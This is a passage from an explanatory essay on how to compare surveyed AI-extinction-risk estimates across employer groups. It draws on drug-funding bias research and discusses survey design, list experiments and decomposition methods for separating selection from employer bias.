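To see how, take two groups with identical views. In each, 30% of people put the risk at 20% and the other 70% put it at 5%, so both groups average 9.5%. Safety staff all think a lot about AI because it is their job. Authors mostly think about it if it worries them, so out of every 100 authors, all 30 worried ones have thought a lot and only 10 of the others have. Among people who have thought a lot, safety staff still average 9.5%, but the authors average

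(30 × 20% + 10 × 5%) / 40 ≈ 16%

The adjusted comparison makes authors look almost seven points more worried than safety staff. This is because authors who have thought a lot about AI are probably worried, whereas safety staff may have done so only because their job requires it. If safety staff really were more worried, the same effect could shrink or reverse that difference.

All three stories are probably true of some people. A student might read about AI risk, become worried, read more, join a safety organisation and then read about it all day. ESPAI asks respondents how much thought they have given the subject, but the answers don't show at which of these stages they did that thinking, so an analyst can't tell from the data whether to adjust for it.

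Other characteristics are safer to adjust for, such as the region where researchers got their undergraduate degree. People nearly always finish that degree before they start a research job, so their employer is unlikely to have influenced where they studied. Adjusting for region would make the comparison between industry and academia fairer. But people who studied in the same region can still differ in their views, knowledge and incentives, so the adjusted gap would still reflect all three.

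Groups are also hard to compare at equal knowledge when their levels of knowledge hardly overlap. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while safety researchers were generally familiar with such terms. Such a comparison would depend on the few academics who know as much as safety staff. Those academics are probably unusual in other ways, and some may work on AI safety themselves.

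### How drug research compares funders

Medical researchers have spent decades studying a similar question, whether studies paid for by drug companies favour those companies' products. They have some important advantages over researchers comparing AI risk estimates by employer. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, so analysts can usually separate them clearly by funding source, and that trials of similar treatments are often uniform enough for their results to be combined.

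Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

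The usual signs of a badly run trial didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most measures and better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Cochrane attributes the difference to an industry bias that standard quality checks don't detect. But a company might also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to believe in, which would be selection.

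*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this problem by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, a rival to Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. With so few trials, even if funding made no difference, Effexor would do better in at most one of those three about 12% of the time. Oostrom therefore combined many such comparisons, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

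On average, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was a sponsor. Oostrom also found that companies fund better drugs and test them against weaker competitors. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials would have confused the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship.

Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes the true value in both fields, which is the true risk in the AI surveys and the real difference between two drugs in Oostrom's comparison. In drug research, subtraction also removes much of what corresponds to selection and missing knowledge, because both sponsors test the same two drugs and each trial assigns patients to them at random. Researchers aren't assigned to employers at random, and nobody has compared the same researcher's opinion under two different employers.

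The direction of the incentive is also clearer for drugs. Wyeth gains if Effexor wins and Eli Lilly gains if Prozac wins, so bias should shift their results in opposite directions. The effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials (83%) than when the comparison included pairs with at least one trial without industry sponsors (39%). AI companies and safety organisations have incentives to give both higher and lower estimates of risk, so no pattern would confirm the bias explanation as clearly.

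### What the drug comparison leaves open

Even Oostrom's method assumes that trials of the same drugs with different funders are otherwise equivalent. The trials looked similar in length, dosage and kinds of patients, and the effect remained, though somewhat smaller, after adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market. But sponsors could have designed their trials differently in ways nobody recorded.

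Most of the effect came from selective publication, which hardly applies to surveys. Trials in which a company's own drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. ESPAI's organisers count an answer whatever it says, so selective publication can't directly distort a comparison between employers. It might do so indirectly if AI companies published reassuring test results and withheld worrying ones, because outsiders' estimates would then be too low even if every respondent was honest.

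The effect of funding is less clear in other reviews. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. These studies compared trials of fairly similar treatments, so a difference is less likely to arise because companies fund better drugs. Overall, commercial funding had no statistically significant link to the size of the reported benefit. The studies that assessed the risk of funder influence found that high-risk trials exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average, but the studies that looked only at who had paid showed no sign of exaggeration.

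*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, cites the 12% figure in its instruction to investigators to describe the funder's role, but its passage on funders omits the overall result. The distinction between a funder's name and its role matters for AI surveys, because knowing where a respondent works doesn't show how much her employer influences her answer.

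Some scholars doubt that funding causes a bias of its own. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that the term "funding bias" stigmatises private research because of its origin. Oostrom's evidence on publication seems to answer the point about mechanism well. But publication bias already has a name and can affect research with any kind of funding, so part of the dispute may be about terminology. Medical researchers have thousands of randomised trials to work from and still disagree about funding bias, whereas surveys of AI safety staff have a few dozen respondents each.

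### What an employer comparison can rule out

Although many situations fit the same averages, a reader willing to make some assumptions can still use the data to set limits on how large an employer effect could be.

In the imaginary survey, the average estimate is 10% among authors and 25% among safety staff. The employer effect is the difference between the safety staff's average and the average the same people would give if they worked where the authors do. Nobody can observe that second average, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. Without further assumptions, working at a safety organisation could therefore have raised the safety staff's average by up to 25 points or lowered it by up to 75.

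If people who take safety jobs would be at least as worried as the authors even in the authors' jobs, the unobserved figure is at least 10%, so the effect of working at a safety organisation is at most 15 points. If working there also doesn't lower people's estimates on average, the effect is between 0 and 15 points. Good evidence that selection accounts for at least five points of the gap would reduce the upper limit to ten.

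The assumption about who takes safety jobs seems fairly sound. The other assumption is more doubtful, because staff who want to sound moderate might lower their estimates. These limits apply to the job's total effect on estimates, including the effect of what people learn there, so they limit upward employer bias only if learning on the job doesn't lower estimates. They don't cover a bias that safety staff share with the authors.

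The data can also test claims that a type of employer strongly biases everyone who works there. Suppose a critic says that working in industry, rather than at a university, biases every researcher's estimate downward by ten percentage points. In ESPAI's 2023 round, the median was 5% for both industry and academic researchers, so without this bias the industry median would have been 15%. Since no answer can be below zero, every industry researcher would have put the risk at 10% or more, whereas at least half of the academics put it at 5% or less.

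The critic can be right only if something else made industry researchers far more worried than academics, and the bias then brought their median back down to the same level. Private evidence can't have made them more worried if most of them have never seen any. Selection could have done so only if companies hired nobody who thought the risk was small, which is very hard to believe. The median without the bias would still have been 15% even if the bias lowers small estimates only as far as zero. Unless the respondents were extremely unrepresentative, the critic's claim is almost certainly false.

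This test does not rule out weaker claims. If working in industry halved researchers' estimates, the industry median would have been 10% without that effect, and an opposite influence of five points would be needed to explain why it matches the academic median. That is possible, though there is no reason to expect it. The test also does not rule out a large bias limited to frontier companies, because too few of their staff answer ESPAI to move the industry average much.

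Likewise, if a job at a safety organisation added 15 points to everyone's estimate, nobody there could answer below 15%. In the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers by Clarke and colleagues, at least half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or less, and one put it at 0.1%. An upward bias that averages 15 points is therefore plausible only if it affects some people much more than others. A job that multiplied everyone's estimate by 2.5 would be consistent with these answers, since a person who started at 0.04% would then answer 0.1%.

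## What would a survey need to record to narrow the explanations?

A survey could narrow the explanations by asking every group the same question at the same time, recording what respondents know, own and have seen, and surveying them again after they change jobs. Each step would measure something that otherwise has to be assumed. Even then, the survey couldn't completely isolate employer bias, because researchers aren't randomly assigned to employers.

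### Sampling every group at once

The published gap between safety organisations and machine learning authors comes from separate surveys, which differ in wording and timing as well as in who answered. Even *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which adapted ESPAI's question, added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. A survey could rule out wording and timing as explanations by asking academics, frontier staff, other industry staff and safety staff the same question in the same month. The groups might still interpret "disempowerment" differently, which organisers could check by asking people to divide their estimate between human extinction and survival without control.

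A survey that invited everyone at the same rate would get few answers from the two groups that matter most. If it got 50 from frontier companies and 20 from safety organisations, and the answers were as spread out as in ESPAI's 2023 round, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two means would be about 12 points. With 200 answers from each group, it would be 4.5 points. Organisers can get closer to 200 by over-sampling, or inviting a larger share of the people in small groups. They would have to give those people's answers less weight in an average for the whole field, but not in each group's own average.

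At a 15% response rate, a survey team would need to send about 1,300 invitations to get 200 responses. AI safety organisations may not employ that many researchers, so the team would probably have to invite every researcher there and persuade a larger share to respond. Frontier companies have enough staff, but a list of conference authors misses many of them. A company could supply names, though employees might then be less frank.

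Response rates by employer would show which group's results are most exposed to non-response bias. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents to the 2023 survey and found that people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. With an overall response rate of 15%, this implies that about 10% of invited industry researchers answered. If industry made up 30% of the non-respondents, about 17% of the other invitees answered.

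Organisers could find out whether people who don't respond hold different views by offering some invitees much more than $50 and estimating the effect, as AI Impacts suggests. They could choose these invitees at random within each employer group. Suppose the higher payment raised a group's response rate from 15% to 30% and lowered its mean risk estimate from 16% to 14%. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for more, the extra respondents must have averaged 12%.

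The 2023 survey first randomised payment, offering $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the survey then offered payment to everyone. But an engineer with valuable shares may ignore even $500, so randomising payment could work worst at frontier companies. It also can't test selection into employment, because it reaches people only after they have chosen their jobs.

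### What to ask each respondent

| Item | Explanation it helps to test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Current and past employers, with dates | Any employer effect | Why people moved |
| Team | Selection within a company | Whether the team attracts worried people or makes them worried |
| Main funder | Employer bias, especially in academia | Whether funders pick people who already agree with them |
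| Shares and options, in broad bands | Employer bias from money | Whether people who own more differ in other ways |
| Access to unreleased models and unpublished test results | Exposure | Why some people have access |
| A short test of the arguments on both sides | Knowledge | Whether worry led people to study |
| Estimate before the current job | Selection into employment | How accurate the memory is |

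A survey would need to record past employers as well as current ones, because people take what they have learned with them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, SMARTmania reports. A survey that recorded only his current job would miss his experience at two frontier companies.

The item on shares is most useful for comparing colleagues. If owning shares lowers people's estimates, staff with large holdings should give lower estimates than teammates who see the same models but own little. This comparison avoids most of the differences between companies and universities. But early employees often own the most shares, and they may have joined for different reasons than later hires.

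To test the effect of early access, organisers could ask respondents whether they have used an unreleased model in the past six months, without asking what they saw. They could then repeat the extinction question after the model's release. Suppose staff with access average 15% before the release and outsiders average 10%. If outsiders rise to 14% and insiders stay at 15%, early access probably explained most of the gap. If outsiders stay at 10%, either the important evidence is still private or something else causes the gap.

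ESPAI's question about prior thought partly measures interest. A short test would measure knowledge better if it covered the main objections as well as the arguments for worrying. Organisers could then check whether people who know both sides are more worried than people who know only one. They should probably ask some sceptics to help write the test.

A survey could test selection into employment most directly by asking respondents what they believed before they took their current jobs. Suppose safety staff's estimates of AI risk now average 25%, and the estimates they remember holding before they joined average 21%. Suppose also that authors' estimates now average 10%, and the ones they remember from a similar time average 9%. Then 12 points of the current 15-point gap existed before the safety staff took their jobs.

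People often remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. If the safety staff had actually averaged 13% before the job, only four points of the gap would have existed then, and the survey would have greatly overstated the effect of selection. Some people may instead exaggerate how much their opinions changed, because a dramatic change of mind makes a better story.

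Asking the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. A standing panel such as LEAP could ask its members the extinction question every year and record job changes. But if 5% of about 340 members moved between sectors each year, only about 17 people would provide useful evidence. Final-year doctoral students would be a better group to follow, since most are about to choose an employer. Some doubt would remain, because a student whose estimate is already rising may choose a safety organisation for that reason and would have become more worried in any job.

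### Would staff answer candidly?

An employee may believe one thing and report another, especially if she fears that her employer could find out. In 2023 ESPAI's organisers promised to anonymise the results, but they emailed private links, so respondents had to trust them to keep that promise. In a fully anonymous survey, everyone uses the same link and a separate form handles payment, so no record ever connects a name to an answer. But organisers then can't verify employers, follow people over time or easily stop someone from answering twice.

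Organisers could randomly assign people to an anonymous link or a private one. If staff at frontier labs gave higher estimates through the anonymous link, some of those with private links were probably understating their concern.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without revealing which of them do. Miller introduced the technique in 1984, according to *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023), which used it to ask people whether they had ever intended to leave their partner. For staff at a frontier company, it could work like this:

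1. Divide the staff into two groups at random.
2. Show the first group three ordinary statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year", "I have lived in more than one country" and "I play a musical instrument".
3. Show the second group the same three statements and a sensitive one: "I think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction".
4. Ask everyone how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.
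5. Subtract the first group's average count from the second group's.

Suppose five people in the first group answer 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.4, and five in the second group answer 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.8. Because staff were divided at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of ordinary statements on average, so the difference of 0.4 suggests that 40% of staff agree with the sensitive statement. If only 25% of a third group agreed when asked directly, about 15% of staff probably hold this view but won't admit it. At a safety organisation, staff might hide the opposite view, that the risk is below 1%.

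Five people per group are far too few in practice, because the ordinary statements add a lot of random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 200 give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a margin of about five points, and a list experiment would need more than 6,000 people to match that. Comparing two employers combines the error in both estimates, so with 400 people from each, the margin for the difference would be about 28 points.

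*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes several ways to reduce this noise. Researchers can give everyone two lists, or add a direct question and combine the results. They can also choose ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person. That choice also protects respondents, since anyone who counts all four statements as true reveals her answer to the sensitive one. Even with these improvements, safety organisations would probably have too few staff for a precise estimate.

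List experiments also depend on people reporting their counts honestly. A nervous employee might say "two" when the true count is three. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) concludes that most published applications of the technique violate its necessary assumptions. Possible reasons are that people misreport even in this format, that the groups aren't assigned at random, or that the sensitive statement changes how people answer the others.

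List experiments suit yes-or-no statements better than probabilities, because respondents report only how many statements on a list are true. To estimate the shares of respondents who put the risk at or above 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, organisers would need four sensitive statements, ideally each with its own large sample. Even then, they couldn't calculate the mean exactly. List experiments also can't detect motivated reasoning, because they detect only answers that people knowingly misreport.

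### Dividing the gap into two parts

Once a survey has recorded these characteristics, analysts can estimate how much of a gap is associated with them. The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition divides a gap in averages into a part associated with measured differences between the groups and a remainder. Economists often use it to study pay gaps between men and women.

In this invented example, the only measured characteristic is whether people know the arguments about AI risk well:

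| Group | Share who know the arguments well | Average estimate among them | Average estimate among the rest | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors | 40% | 16% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety staff | 90% | 27% | 7% | 25% |

The gap is 15 points. Among authors, those who know the arguments well give estimates ten points higher than the rest. If 90% of authors knew them well and this difference stayed the same, the authors' average would be 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 6% = 15%, five points higher than it is. The decomposition is then

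gap = difference in knowledge × ten points + remainder

15 = (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 + 10

So five points match the difference in knowledge, and ten remain. When there are more characteristics, analysts use a regression to estimate how strongly each one is associated with the answers, then add up a product like this for each.

The result depends on which group the analysts start from. Among safety staff, people who know the arguments well give estimates 20 points higher than the rest. If only 40% of safety staff knew them well, the group's average estimate would be 0.4 × 27% + 0.6 × 7% = 15%, ten points below the actual 25%. With the same survey data, this calculation therefore associates ten points of the gap with knowledge and leaves five unexplained. Analysts should publish both versions.

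The remainder includes the effect of everything the survey didn't measure, so it isn't necessarily bias. It could come entirely from selection if safety staff were already more worried before they were hired, or from exposure if they had seen private test results. A crude test of knowledge would also inflate the remainder by missing real differences in what people understand.

The matched part can also contain bias, for example if safety staff have mostly read one side of the debate. If analysts add share ownership to the measured characteristics, any effect of owning shares goes into the matched part, so the remainder leaves out the kind of bias that critics of AI companies worry about most. Adding characteristics such as knowledge also raises the earlier problem of confounders and mediators, which the decomposition does not solve.

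### Publishing the results

For each employer group, a report should give the number of respondents, the full distribution of answers, and, with margins of error, the mean and the share at or above fixed thresholds such as 1%, 10% and 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, suspects that some casual readers mistake such margins for the range of opinion. In his reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI, the median expert gave a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048, but the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%.

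The full distribution matters partly because the mean barely changes when low answers differ. Adamczewski notes that answers of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%, while 0.1% and 10% have a mean of 5.05%, even though one answer is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds, which averages on a multiplicative scale, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%, but it doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many ESPAI respondents did on timing. If company staff tended to answer 0.1% where academics answered 1%, the difference would be clear in the distributions but might not show in the means.

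Before they see the answers, organisers should also decide which comparisons to make. With four employer groups, three versions of the extinction question and three statistics, there are 54 possible pairwise comparisons, and about three would be significant by chance alone. Grace and colleagues preregistered the 2023 survey and its analysis, so this wouldn't be new for ESPAI. A plan for comparing employers should name the main comparison, define the groups and specify how to classify people with two employers.

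Naming a main comparison would also make it harder for readers to pick the result they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported when respondents expected machines to be able to do every task or every occupation. Six of these gave only the much earlier date for tasks, and the seventh gave both dates.

Publishing the data would let other people check the analysis, but it could expose respondents in small groups. For example, a safety organisation may have only one researcher who used to work at OpenAI and still owns its shares. Averages can also reveal individual answers, because in a group of two, either person can work out the other's estimate from the average and their own.

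Organisers could merge groups of fewer than, say, ten people, publish the value of shares in broad bands, and keep the detailed file private. Outside researchers could send in code to run on that file and receive results only for large enough groups. The code would have to run without its author's help. Adamczewski had to rewrite ESPAI's analysis because the steps of the old version had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. A university data archive could hold the file and run the code, which might reassure respondents and critics who distrust the organisers.
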